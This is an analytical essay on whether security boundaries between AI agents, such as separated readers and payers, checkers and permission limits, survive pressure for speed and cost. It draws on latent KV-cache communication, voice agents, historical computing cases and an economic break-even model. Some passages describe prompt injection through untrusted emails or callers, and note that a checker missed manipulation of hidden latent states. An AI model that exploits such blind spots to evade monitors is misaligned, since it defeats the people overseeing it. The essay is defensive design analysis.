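Communicating in text takes time, because one agent has to write each message a token at a time and the next has to process it again. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, in which all the agents run on copies of the same model and only the last one writes text. Each of the others reasons by feeding its internal state back into itself instead of choosing words, then passes its key-value cache to the next agent. This cache holds the model's stored computation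 for everything it has processed, the same kind of data that prompt caching reuses.

LatentMAS used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens than similar teams that exchange text, and ran 4 to 4.3 times faster. On one set of easy science questions, it used an average of 581 tokens, fewer than both a text-based team (2,420) and a single agent (724).

Sharing a cache is a problem for a safety boundary because the cache includes the sender's whole input as well as its conclusions. If the invoice reader passed its cache to the payer, the payer would receive the strangers' emails in another form. In a later system, described in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), the cache grows with every agent because each adds its own states to everything it received.

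A person or checker can't read an agent's cache directly. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, had agents send a short readable message along with the cache, which averaged about 279 MB per problem. On 65 problems with the evidence divided among several agents, this team got 33.8% exactly right, compared with 23.1% for a text-only team. But a checker that read the messages missed manipulation of the hidden states. A cryptographic signature detected every change made to the cache in transit, but it can't show that the sender's own cache was harmless, because a deceived reader agent would still sign its cache correctly.

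Some of the reported benefit of latent communication may not come from communication. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave the receiving agent a cache from a different question. On most standard benchmarks with the Qwen3 models they tested, the swap changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points, the average gain that LatentMAS reports over text. On a set of medical questions, a blank cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points but a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4, so the receiver apparently needed a well-formed cache but not one from the same question.

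The cache's content mattered a great deal when only the sender had the facts needed to answer a question. The main model tested answered 100% of these questions correctly with the right cache, compared with about 24% when the cache came from a sender without those facts. Divided agents are in the same position, so exchanging caches is most useful to them when it also carries the most information across the boundary.

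A developer could still use this method between agents that are allowed to see the same text, and keep readable, restricted messages wherever an agent that reads untrusted text communicates with one that has permission to act. But the agents would need compatible models, so a company couldn't easily pair a cheap model for reading with a stronger one for making payments.

### Voice agents

Commercial voice agents have already gone through a similar change. The older design is a chain of three models. The first turns speech into text, the second chooses the response and any actions, and the third turns the response into speech. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) points out that each handoff adds delay. A single audio model avoids these handoffs and can also pick up tone and pacing, which a transcript loses.

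The chain has a side benefit for safety, because software can read the text between the stages. OpenAI's *Voice agents* still recommends the chain to developers who need to see each stage. These developers can check the caller's words before the agent responds, and approve its answer before turning it into speech.

A single audio model may start answering before the transcript of what the caller just said arrives. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* calls this transcript a "rough guide" to the caller's words, not an exact copy of what the model understood. A developer can get a better transcript by running the model a second time, but that brings back part of the cost. In OpenAI's text framework, filters can also hide earlier messages from the next agent when one agent hands off to another. These filters don't currently work in these audio sessions, so the next agent gets the whole conversation.

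Other checks still work. The model still requests tools in a structured format, and a developer can require approval before a tool runs. Software can also check the answer in parallel, every 100 characters, while the agent speaks. Because text is generated faster than it is spoken, the check has a few seconds' lead and can often stop a bad answer before the caller hears it.

OpenAI's newest design, GPT-Live, splits the agent again. One model listens and speaks continuously, and hands difficult questions and tool use to a separate text model such as GPT-6 Astra. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that this keeps the conversation going while the slower model works. The need for speed led OpenAI to separate the two models instead of merging them. OpenAI also has to rebuild separate messages from the continuous speech, partly because some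 of its safety systems still process conversations one turn at a time.

The split keeps tools away from the model that talks to the caller, and the developer's application controls permissions. But the text model receives the conversation, so a caller's false claims can still reach the part that acts.

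## Earlier separations dropped or kept under pressure for speed

OpenAI's newest voice design is too new to tell whether its split will last, but some older systems have longer records. Microsoft, Google and Uber each dropped a boundary or check that had become a nuisance. Google also added one despite its overhead, and the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, kept theirs and later made it compulsory.

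### Windows NT moves its graphics into the kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and can read or change anything in memory. Ordinary programs run in processes, each with its own memory, and have to go through the kernel for everything else. A kernel flaw can therefore give an attacker control of the whole computer, while a flaw in an ordinary program usually endangers only that program.

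Up to version 3.51 of Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses, the code that drew windows and text ran in its own process outside the kernel. To draw something, a program sent this process a message and waited. Microsoft's *MS Windows NT Kernel-mode User and GDI White Paper* gives the time for this exchange as 60 to 70 microseconds on a 100 MHz Pentium, compared with 4 to 5 microseconds for a direct call to the kernel. Microsoft's *Performance and Memory* gives at least 70 microseconds for the exchange on a slightly slower processor, and the same 4 to 5 for the direct call.

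Microsoft had already spent three years reducing the overhead of this exchange by sending drawing commands in batches, putting large pictures in shared memory, and keeping copies of data that programs often needed. For version 4.0, released in 1996, it moved the graphics code into the kernel. Microsoft expected customers to compare the new version with Windows 95, which had weaker protection but drew graphics faster. A pinball game that had been almost unplayable on version 3.51 now ran as well as on Windows 95, and PowerPoint displayed slides 15% to 20% faster.

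The gain on everyday work was probably smaller. Microsoft mentions hundreds of graphics calls per second. At 500 calls per second, the old design, which took 65 microseconds per call, would use about 3% of the processor's time, and the new one about 0.2%. Microsoft expected version 4.0 as a whole to run about as fast as version 3.51, because a more elaborate interface would use up most of the savings.

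Microsoft defended the move in the white paper as part of a wider argument about microkernels. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions in the kernel and runs everything else, such as file systems and hardware drivers, in separate processes. Microsoft called the pure form of this design "commercially impractical" because it was too slow, and thought its benefits were small anyway. If a faulty file system crashes outside the kernel, the computer keeps running but can't reach its disks, so the user is hardly better off. By the same reasoning, moving the graphics code couldn't make NT less reliable, because NT already shut down whenever the graphics process failed.

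The paper also said that the move would make no difference to security, and gave no reason except NT's modular design. But the argument about crashes doesn't extend to attacks. An attacker who takes over graphics code inside the kernel gets full control of the system, rather than just the permissions of a single graphics process. Microsoft's *Reliability and Robustness*, from a technical guide to the same version of NT, acknowledged that the graphics code could now overwrite the core of the operating system, but noted that hardware drivers had always been able to do this. Even before the move, an attacker who controlled the graphics process might have done serious damage, because that process held special privileges.

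### Attacks on the graphics code

*Inside Win32k Exploitation* describes what happened next. Win32k is the graphics code in the kernel. The paper comes from Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks.

Many of the attacks exploit another shortcut that Microsoft took for speed. It left some of the graphics data in the programs' own memory to avoid extra switches between programs and the kernel. Win32k therefore sometimes has to pause and call back into a program. During the pause, a malicious program can destroy an object that Win32k is still using and exploit the resulting error.

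Tarjei Mandt demonstrated many such flaws in 2011, fifteen years after the move, and Microsoft fixed most of them. In 2019 Gil Dabah showed that a program could still cause trouble indirectly, by destroying an object that Win32k had protected in order to affect one that it hadn't. Microsoft patched another flaw involving these callbacks in 2021. Reports in January 2022 described attackers using a very similar flaw that the patch had failed to prevent. Exploits for both flaws gave an ordinary program the highest privileges on the computer.

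Microsoft has restricted Win32k but left it in the kernel, where it still was in 2022, 26 years after the move. Attackers need the kernel's memory addresses to target their changes, and successive versions of Windows 10 hid those addresses from programs. Programs had misused one function, so Microsoft also stopped it from writing to kernel memory except under one condition.

### How many flaws a split kernel would have contained

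We can't know how Windows would have fared with its graphics left outside the kernel. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, tried to answer the general question using Linux, which also keeps most of its services in the kernel. They took all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated critical and asked what each would have let an attacker do in an operating system with the same features built on a microkernel. Two of them judged each flaw separately and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little information to classify.

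| Effect of splitting the kernel | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw does no harm | 33 | 29% |
| The flaw does no harm if mathematical proof has also ruled out errors in the microkernel | 12 | 11% |
| An attacker can stop a service but can't read or change data | 19 | 17% |
| An attacker can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for wireless USB devices. In Linux, an attacker could exploit it with a specially made network message to crash the computer or possibly take it over. In a split system, the attacker would control only the driver, and programs that didn't use such devices would be unaffected. Splitting the system would not help against another flaw, in a touchscreen driver, that let attackers rewrite the software that starts the phone, because that software runs before any kernel does.

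Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. This is a best case, because the split system is hypothetical and they assume the program running on it takes every precaution against the services it depends on, which few real programs do. They also don't count any new flaws that splitting might introduce, for example in the messages between parts. Heiser, who has spent about 25 years developing microkernels, accepts in the comments on his blog post *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (microkerneldude, 2018) that keeping a real system strictly modular might be harder than expected, though he considers the risk low.

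The results are less favourable for graphics than for most other services. According to Heiser's post, most of the 43 partly contained flaws gave attackers control of the graphics chip. The attackers could then change what appears on the screen and trick the user into typing a password. Leaving NT's graphics outside the kernel would probably have made later attacks less severe, but not harmless.

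Later evidence also weakens Microsoft's claim that the design was too slow. Biggs and colleagues report that a message and its reply take 500 to 800 processor cycles on L4, a microkernel first described in 1993. NT's old exchange took 6,000 to 7,000 cycles on the 100 MHz Pentium, and its direct kernel call took 400 to 500. The comparison is loose, because the processors differ and NT's exchange did more work, but it suggests that much of the delay came from NT's design rather than the boundary itself. Microsoft's pessimism was understandable at the time. Earlier microkernels had been slow, and IBM lost about $2 billion on one microkernel-based system.

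Speed may no longer be the main obstacle to separation. A reader of Heiser's post objected that no microkernel system could run all the usual Linux software, and Heiser replied that anyone who wants full Linux compatibility is stuck with Linux. Once thousands of programs depend on a merged design, splitting it again takes far more work than keeping it split would have.

### Chrome stops asking about certificates

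When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that the site belongs to the bank. If a thief copies the site's secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. In early 2012, every major desktop browser checked with the authority during the connection to see whether the certificate was still valid. The authority was a separate checker, somewhat like the one in the invoice assistant.

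Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, announced in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012) that Google planned to drop the browser's online check for revoked certificates. A successful check took a median of about 300 milliseconds, and the average was nearly a second because some took much longer. The check also let the certificate authority see which sites a user was visiting.

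Langley's stronger argument was that the check rarely stopped an attacker, and he compared it to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Browsers accepted the certificate if the authority didn't answer, because hotel networks often block everything except their own sign-in page until the guest logs in, and because a fault at one authority would otherwise make many websites unreachable. But an attacker who can impersonate a bank to a user usually controls that user's connection, and so can also block the check.

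ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) explains that the check also fails to stop attackers who can redirect a website's visitors but can't block the check. They can supply an old answer from before the revocation, which remains valid for days. They can also get a new certificate, because authorities confirm who owns a site by sending an email or looking for a particular page on it, and the attacker now controls the site. Langley thought the check was still useful for signed programs that arrive by email, since the sender usually can't interfere with the recipient's connection.

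Google replaced the check with a list of important revocations, which it compiled daily and sent to every copy of Chrome through the update system. An attacker can defeat the list only by blocking a user's updates continuously from the moment of revocation, not just during the attack. But the list was far from complete. Langley had hoped authorities would mark which revocations mattered, but most didn't, and the list couldn't hold the huge number of revocations that followed a serious flaw in common encryption software in 2014. Users could still turn the online check back on, and Chrome kept it for a more expensive type of certificate.

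The delay turned out to be temporary. *Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation*, by Zhu, Amann and Heidemann, reports on 56 days of traffic at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2015 and on tests run in January 2016. The median check took about 20 milliseconds, because authorities now answered 94% of requests through networks of servers close to users. That was about a tenth of the time needed to set up a secure connection, and a browser that did both at once would almost never make the user wait. Berkeley has a fast connection, so other users probably waited longer. Even in the January tests from Berkeley, 22% of checks took more than 150 milliseconds.

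Zhu and colleagues conclude that the check is worth having, but they didn't test whether it stops attacks, and faster answers don't help if an attacker can block them. The ten most common revoked certificates in their data belonged to old software and to web addresses that no longer worked. If Langley is right about attackers, the harm that the check prevents (*H*) is close to zero for websites, and Google had reason to drop the check even at a delay of 20 milliseconds.

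### Uber's second operator

Uber's self-driving test cars originally carried two employees. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and could take over, while the other sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet mounted in the car. Uber told investigators that the tablet had made the recording simpler and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The investigators' report doesn't give the cost of the second employee, but the same staff can run twice as many cars with one person in each.

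On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been streaming a video on a phone and looked up about a second before impact. The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, did not list the removal of the second operator in its statement of probable cause. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB attributed the crash to the operator's failure to watch the road because of the phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with people's tendency to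 stop paying attention to a system that usually works. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's lack of oversight.

In the report's detailed findings, the NTSB concluded that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do, took away a layer of protection, and worsened the harm from Uber's weak supervision. The agency found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down, but it did not find that a second operator would have prevented the crash. A second operator might well have been looking at the laptop, but would probably have noticed a colleague watching a video. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its safety rules, which is hard to do when each operator works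 alone in a car.

Uber had removed other protections too. It had switched off the car maker's emergency braking because that system's radar could interfere with Uber's own. To avoid reacting to false alarms, it had programmed its software to wait a second before braking hard and to rely on the operator in the meantime. Cameras inside the cars could have partly replaced the second person, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Each of these decisions made safety depend more on the one remaining operator.

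Uber's second operator was there mainly to record events, and the protection was a side benefit. When the tablet took over the recording, Uber lost its everyday reason to pay for a second operator. A cheaper model can similarly remove a company's reason to keep its agent split.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it started again in December 2018, it put two people in each car and made the second officially responsible for watching the road as well as recording events. It also installed a camera that sounds an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

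### Chrome gives each website its own process

Six years after dropping the certificate check, Google added Site Isolation to Chrome. It gives each website its own processes, which made the browser slower and increased its memory use. Chrome already ran web page code in processes with limited access to the computer, but pages from different websites could share a process. A malicious page that exploited a browser flaw could then read data from another site in the same process, such as the user's email.

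In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) describe how they and their colleagues at Google built Site Isolation with almost 450,000 lines of code. They measured its overhead over two weeks in October 2018 by comparing equal groups of Chrome users on Windows, with and without it.

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Page processes, median user | 4.4 | 6.2 |
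| Total memory, median user | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Time until a fairly fast page begins to appear | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same, after pressing "back" or "forward" | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Total memory rose by 9% to 13%, and pages took at most 2.25% longer to begin appearing. The delay would have been about 5% if Chrome didn't keep a spare process ready for the next website. Chrome also starts a new process while it waits for the network, which hides much of the delay. This doesn't help when a user goes back to a page the browser has already stored, so the delay there was much larger. The memory increase for a single page could also be far higher, reaching 89% in a laboratory test of a page that needed ten processes.

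The Chrome team began Site Isolation because of flaws in the browser itself. Reis and colleagues counted 94 flaws reported between 2014 and 2018 that let one site read another's pages. Site Isolation protects against this kind of flaw, with some exceptions. The project became urgent when researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks on processors that can let a web page read the memory of its own process even if the browser has no flaws.

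Browser makers first tried other defences. They made the browser's clocks less precise, because the attacks depend on exact timing, and changed how browsers run code, which slowed some programs by up to 15%. The Chrome team judged that neither would stop all the attacks. Once Site Isolation was running, Chrome restored the precise clocks and removed the changes that slowed programs, which offset part of Site Isolation's own overhead.

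Google also weakened the boundary to keep websites working. It grouped all addresses under one domain, such as a company's shop and its forum, because up to 13.4% of page loads depend on combining such addresses. The boundary doesn't cover images and scripts from other sites, which pages have always been able to include. A stricter boundary would have broken many pages, much as a strict plan makes CaMeL fail at ordinary tasks.

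In the six months before the launch, Chrome received nine reports of flaws that let one site read another's pages. In the six months after, it received two, and Site Isolation contained both. These numbers are small, and the drop may partly reflect researchers moving on to other targets. The team that built Site Isolation also wrote the paper, but its overhead figures are fairly trustworthy because they come from comparing groups of real users.

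According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, the boundary covers all sites on desktop computers, but only sites that users log in to on Android. This is probably because phones have less memory to spare. The Hacker News (2021) reports that Mozilla, also responding to Spectre, started a similar project for Firefox in April 2018 and began releasing it in 2021. Google's competitors therefore didn't avoid the overhead for long.

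### OpenSSH splits off its powers

Strangers can send data to OpenSSH without logging in. Until its developers split it into parts, the whole program ran with the computer's highest privileges, which it needs to check passwords and open sessions. A single programming mistake could therefore give a stranger control of the entire machine.

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman describe how they split OpenSSH in two. One part handles everything that arrives over the network. Before login, it has no privileges and can't read any files. The other part, the monitor, keeps the privileges and does a few specific jobs at the first part's request. It accepts only requests that make sense at that stage of the login, and shuts down if it receives any other. The first part can have the monitor sign a message, but never receives the signing key. An attacker who takes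 over the first part is in much the same position as one who deceives the invoice reader.

Provos and colleagues found no noticeable slowdown from splitting the program. A login took 0.774 seconds with the split and 0.767 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Copying a 10 MB file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. They changed about 950 of the program's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000.

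The split would have limited the damage from several earlier flaws in OpenSSH, including some that nobody knew about when the developers built the split. One was in a compression library written by others, so reviewing OpenSSH's own code could not have revealed it. The split left about a third of the code, including the libraries, running with privileges, where mistakes can still be dangerous.

OpenSSH's developers made its privilege separation harder to remove over time. An early version of the instructions says the separation is on by default and controlled by a setting. On systems that lacked a certain way of sharing memory, users had to turn off compression to get the full benefit of the separation. A later version says that the separation "is now mandatory".

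### Comparing the five

| Case | Delay that users noticed | Evidence of benefit at the time | Who could switch it off | Did an attack prompt the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT graphics outside the kernel (dropped) | Yes, in games and slides | None published; Microsoft expected no loss of security | Microsoft | No |
| Chrome's certificate check (replaced) | About 0.3 seconds at the median | Weak, because attackers could block it | Google, through the default; users could turn it back on | No |
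| Uber's second operator (dropped, then restored) | None; the cost was in staff | None measured | Uber | Not the removal; a fatal crash came before the return |
| Chrome's Site Isolation (kept) | Slight, except when going back to a page | 94 past flaws of the kind it contains | Google, through the default | Partly; Spectre made it urgent |
| OpenSSH's split (kept) | None | Several past flaws that it would have contained | At first whoever ran the server; later nobody, short of changing the program | Past flaws, but no single attack |

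Both boundaries that lasted added little delay by the time users got them, and their developers could point to specific flaws that the boundaries would have contained. Much of the difference in delay comes from how often the parts have to communicate. If work crosses a boundary *n* times a second and each crossing adds *d* seconds, the boundary takes up a fraction *nd* of the time. NT's graphics crossed hundreds of times a second, while OpenSSH's two parts exchange a few short messages during a login and never pass large files between them.

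By this measure, most divided agents look more like the cases that failed. In the invoice example, separation made one payment take 75% longer, and in one test CaMeL took about 14 times as long as an undefended agent. By contrast, Site Isolation and OpenSSH typically added a few percent or less. Checks done by ordinary code are the exception among agents. Six of them would add less than 0.06 seconds to a 24-second payment, or about 0.25%. If agents follow the same pattern as the earlier cases, boundaries enforced by ordinary code should outlast those that need several extra calls to a model.

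The Chrome team and NT's designers both worked hard to reduce the overhead, with very different results. Early measurements can also be misleading. The certificate check became about fifteen times faster in four years, and L4 showed that messages between processes could be much faster than NT's. A company that merges its agent's parts because of this year's delay may find that the delay would soon have disappeared.

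Some mergers are also much easier to undo than others. Uber restored its second operator about nine months after the crash, since it only had to hire and train people. Moving Windows NT's graphics into the kernel required new drivers from hardware makers, and moving them back out would presumably require new ones too. Restoring an agent's approval step would resemble Uber's case, while separating roles that a company has trained into one model and built its other software around would be more like the Windows case.

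Developers made all the main decisions in these cases, whereas many users have themselves switched off their coding agents' permission checks. Site Isolation and OpenSSH's split had the advantage of never prompting the user.

### Why these cases are weak evidence

These five cases are not a representative sample, because they were chosen for being famous, well documented and clearly relevant to the question. A boundary that a company quietly removed without consequences, or considered and never built, rarely gets a report. The Uber case is known in detail because someone died. The five cases therefore can't show how often pressure for speed removes a boundary, or how often removing one does harm.

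Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of four two-valued factors, which have sixteen possible combinations. Both boundaries that lasted had low cost and good evidence of benefit, so either factor alone might have been enough. A low-cost, well-supported boundary that a company dropped anyway would be very informative, but none of the five cases is one. The accounts of costs and motives come largely from the people who made the decisions.

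Agents differ from these systems. An operating system can stop one process from reading another's memory whatever program the process runs, but an agent's parts usually have to exchange text, and correctly formatted text can still be false. NT's separate graphics process did the same drawing as the kernel version, only more slowly, whereas a divided agent may fail to finish its task.

A better test would choose the boundaries before anyone knew what would happen to them. Researchers could list every check and permission limit in the main agent products today, record what each one costs and who can turn it off, and see which are still there in two years.

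## Who pays for separation and who gains from it

Whether a boundary between agents is still there in two years will depend partly on who loses money if the deployer removes it: the deployer itself, its customers, its bank or strangers.

### The break-even rule

The deployer's comparison is easier to apply with the prevented harm, *H*, split into chances and a loss. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a task ends in harm without the boundary, *p*₁ the chance with it, and *L* the loss when that happens, so that *H* = (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L*. Leaving aside the performance benefit and outside pressure, a deployer that bears a share *s* of the losses saves money by keeping the boundary if

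*s*(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *c*.

The overhead, *c*, includes waiting and failed tasks. The table applies the rule to an agent whose boundary costs 5 cents per task. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Risk removed per task | Loss | Deployer's share | Benefit to deployer | Worth 5 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer bears every loss | 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | 100% | $0.20 | Yes |
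| Others bear most of the loss | 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | 20% | $0.04 | No |
| A better model resists most attacks | 1 in 1,000,000 | $20,000 | 100% | $0.02 | No |
| The better model also gets wider permissions | 1 in 1,000,000 | $200,000 | 100% | $0.20 | Yes |

In the second row, the boundary prevents four times as much harm as it costs, but the deployer drops it. The deployer would keep it only if it bore more than 25% of the losses. In the third row, the boundary costs more than the harm it prevents, so nobody should want the deployer to keep it. Some collapse back into single agents would therefore be harmless or even sensible.

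In the fourth row, the company also gives the better model a higher payment limit. Each failure then costs ten times as much, so the boundary is worth its cost again.

The result also depends heavily on the kind of boundary. A boundary that cost 63 cents per invoice, as estimated earlier for CaMeL on Gemini, would fail the test in every row. A few lines of code that compare account numbers would pass in every row because they cost a fraction of a cent.

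Deployers can't easily learn these numbers from experience. A company that pays 50 invoices a week makes 2,600 payments a year. Using the first row's figures, the boundary would cost it $130 a year and save it $520 a year on average, but the saving would come from preventing one $20,000 fraud about every 38 years. A manager who removed the boundary would probably see lower costs and no fraud for the rest of their career.

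### What an average leaves out

The rule multiplies a chance by a loss, which works badly for rare disasters. Suppose each task also carries a 1 in 100 million chance of a $20 million loss to other people. That adds 20 cents to the expected harm per task. But a company worth $2 million can't pay more than $2 million, so even if a court held it fully responsible, the risk would add only 2 cents per task to the company's own expected loss. For losses that fall on the company itself, though, owners who fear bankruptcy may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk.

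Linked failures cause a similar problem. If 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious loss in a given year and their failures are unrelated, about 100 suffer one each year, and a bank or an insurer can plan for that. If they all run the same model and the same attack works on all of them, they might have no losses for decades and then 10,000 at once. The average is still 100 a year, but no single company accounts for the effect on the bank that has to refund everyone in the same month.

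The rule also treats *p*₀ as fixed, but attackers choose their targets. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns an average of $10 from each company with an undivided agent. The attacker would lose money if there were 1,000 such companies but make $50,000 if there were 10,000. A company that estimates its risk while most others are still protected will therefore underestimate it, and each company that drops its boundary makes attacks on the rest a little more profitable.

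The security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), gave a numerical argument for why attackers have the advantage. Take a large program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds a great many, but probably not that one. (Anderson puts the defender's total at 100,000 flaws and the chance of catching the attacker's at 10%, but his own figures make it about 10,000 and 1%, which strengthens the point.)

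Anderson considers one solution, which is to make the security-critical part of a system small enough for its developers to find the flaws. This favours a short gate written in ordinary code over a checker that is itself a large model. He doubted that platform vendors would build such small parts soon, because such parts make applications harder to develop, which makes the platform less attractive to developers.

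### When somebody else bears the loss

Anderson's best-known example of *s* concerns cash machines. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

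The countries surely differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from liability. But it suggests that bearing more of the losses can lead a firm to choose its protections better, as well as buy more of them. For agents, that might mean a cheap check on account numbers instead of an expensive separate model for every step.

Some harm falls on people who have no dealings with the deployer. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian on attacks that flood a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers. Varian observed that computer owners might gladly spend $100 to protect themselves, but few would spend even $1 to stop their machines from attacking Amazon. An agent that an attacker uses to send malicious emails to a company's suppliers creates the same problem. Varian proposed charging the network operators that carried the traffic, since they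 could press their users to install protection or supply it themselves. Vendors of agent platforms are in a similar position, because one change to a default can reach every customer.

Lawsuits are another way to move losses back to the deployer. As an article in Lawfare argues about AI developers, the prospect of adverse judgments and costly settlements can push companies towards safer practices. Let *a* be the share of the harm that a deployer bears directly and *q* the chance that victims recover the rest from it. Its effective share is then

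*s* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

In the table's second row, *a* is 20% and the deployer needs a share above 25% to keep the boundary, so *q* would only have to exceed 6.25%. Even fairly unreliable courts could change the decision in a case like this. They would have much less effect where the overhead is high, or where victims can't tell that an agent caused their loss.

### Buyers who can't see the boundary

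A customer who would suffer the whole loss might pay extra for a divided agent if they could recognise one. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analysed markets in which sellers know the quality of a product and buyers don't. Anderson applies the idea to security, using an example of 200 used cars. Half are good and worth $3,000 each, and half are bad and worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price drops to $1,000.

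Suppose, again with invented figures, that several vendors sell invoice assistants they all describe as secure. A divided assistant costs 5 cents more per invoice to run and saves the buyer 20 cents in fraud. If half of the assistants are divided and buyers can't tell which, they will pay up to 10 cents extra for any of them. An honest vendor keeps 5 cents of that, while a vendor that falsely claims to divide its assistant keeps all 10. More vendors will then stop dividing their assistants. Once fewer than a quarter are divided, the extra price no longer covers the 5 cents, and the honest vendors have to stop dividing theirs too.

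Business customers are slightly less helpless than people buying used cars because they can ask for a design document, hire a testing firm, or talk to other customers. Google's description of Chrome's critic gives buyers something specific to check. But documentation can describe a boundary between parts that all share one bank password, and an outsider can't detect the shared password by using the product. In a later survey of the field, Anderson and Moore treat measurement as a challenge in its own right.

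A warranty would deal with both problems. A vendor that promised to refund every fraud its assistant let through would bear 100% of the loss. Leaving out the boundary would then save it 5 cents per invoice but add 20 cents in refunds. Only a vendor with a good boundary could offer that promise cheaply, so buyers could also treat the promise as evidence of a good boundary. But the vendor would need enough money to honour it after a linked failure, and the two sides would have to agree on when the agent was to blame.

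Vendors also have to please the developers who build on their platforms. Anderson uses this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 had so little security, and why most applications on Windows NT ran with administrator privileges, which made its access controls irrelevant. Compulsory security would have made developers' work harder, and in a market where the early leader tends to win, it was rational for vendors to release quickly and fix security later. The defaults of the agent frameworks fit this explanation, because a sub-agent that inherits every tool works the first time a developer tries it, while a properly restricted one may stop with a permission error.

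### When a vendor pays for the check

Anthropic nevertheless stopped charging subscribers for auto mode's checker. A vendor can have several reasons to cover a cost that its customers wouldn't pay.

A vendor can spread the cost of developing a checker over many more actions than a single customer can. If a checker costs $5 million to develop, a company whose agent takes 100,000 actions would pay $50 per action to build its own, while a vendor that checks a billion actions would pay half a cent per action. The vendor also has more to lose from a bad incident, since a single customer's deleted database can discourage thousands of others from buying. That gives it a reason to prevent some harm it isn't legally responsible for, though mainly harm that gets publicity.

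A check can also increase sales. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers' use of tokens, and an agent that can safely run for longer without a person uses more of them. As an invented example, suppose a vendor spends 60 cents of each dollar of sales on computing and keeps 40. A checker that raises computing costs by 5% takes 3 cents, leaving 37. The vendor earns as much as before if longer runs raise its sales by about 8%. The argument is weaker for customers on a flat monthly subscription, because their extra use brings in no more money unless they move to a more expensive plan.

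Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how computing costs and price cuts could strain this arrangement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in three months, and a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million loss. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to buying computing power on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. Price reductions and discounts also cut its revenue growth by about $600 million.

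The loss is a limited guide to Anthropic's ability to pay for checks, because it includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation scheme. Without them, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The fall in the adjusted operating margin, from 19% to 15%, is a better sign of pressure, because that measure excludes the donations and pay in shares.

Anthropic hasn't published what its checks cost. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026), from a small business site, puts computing and infrastructure costs at about $9.8 billion, or 58% of the quarter's revenue, up from 48%. If checks made up 1% of that spending, they would cost $98 million a quarter, and at 5% they would cost $490 million, not far below the whole operating loss. The true share could be below 1%, since staged checks and prompt caching make auto mode's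 reviews cheap.

A chip shortage raises the cost further. A check costs a vendor only electricity and wear when it has spare capacity, but when customers are waiting, each check displaces work the vendor could have sold or forces it to buy more of the expensive short-term capacity. Pressure to drop free checks should be strongest during shortages. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects its own dedicated infrastructure to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, which would ease that pressure.

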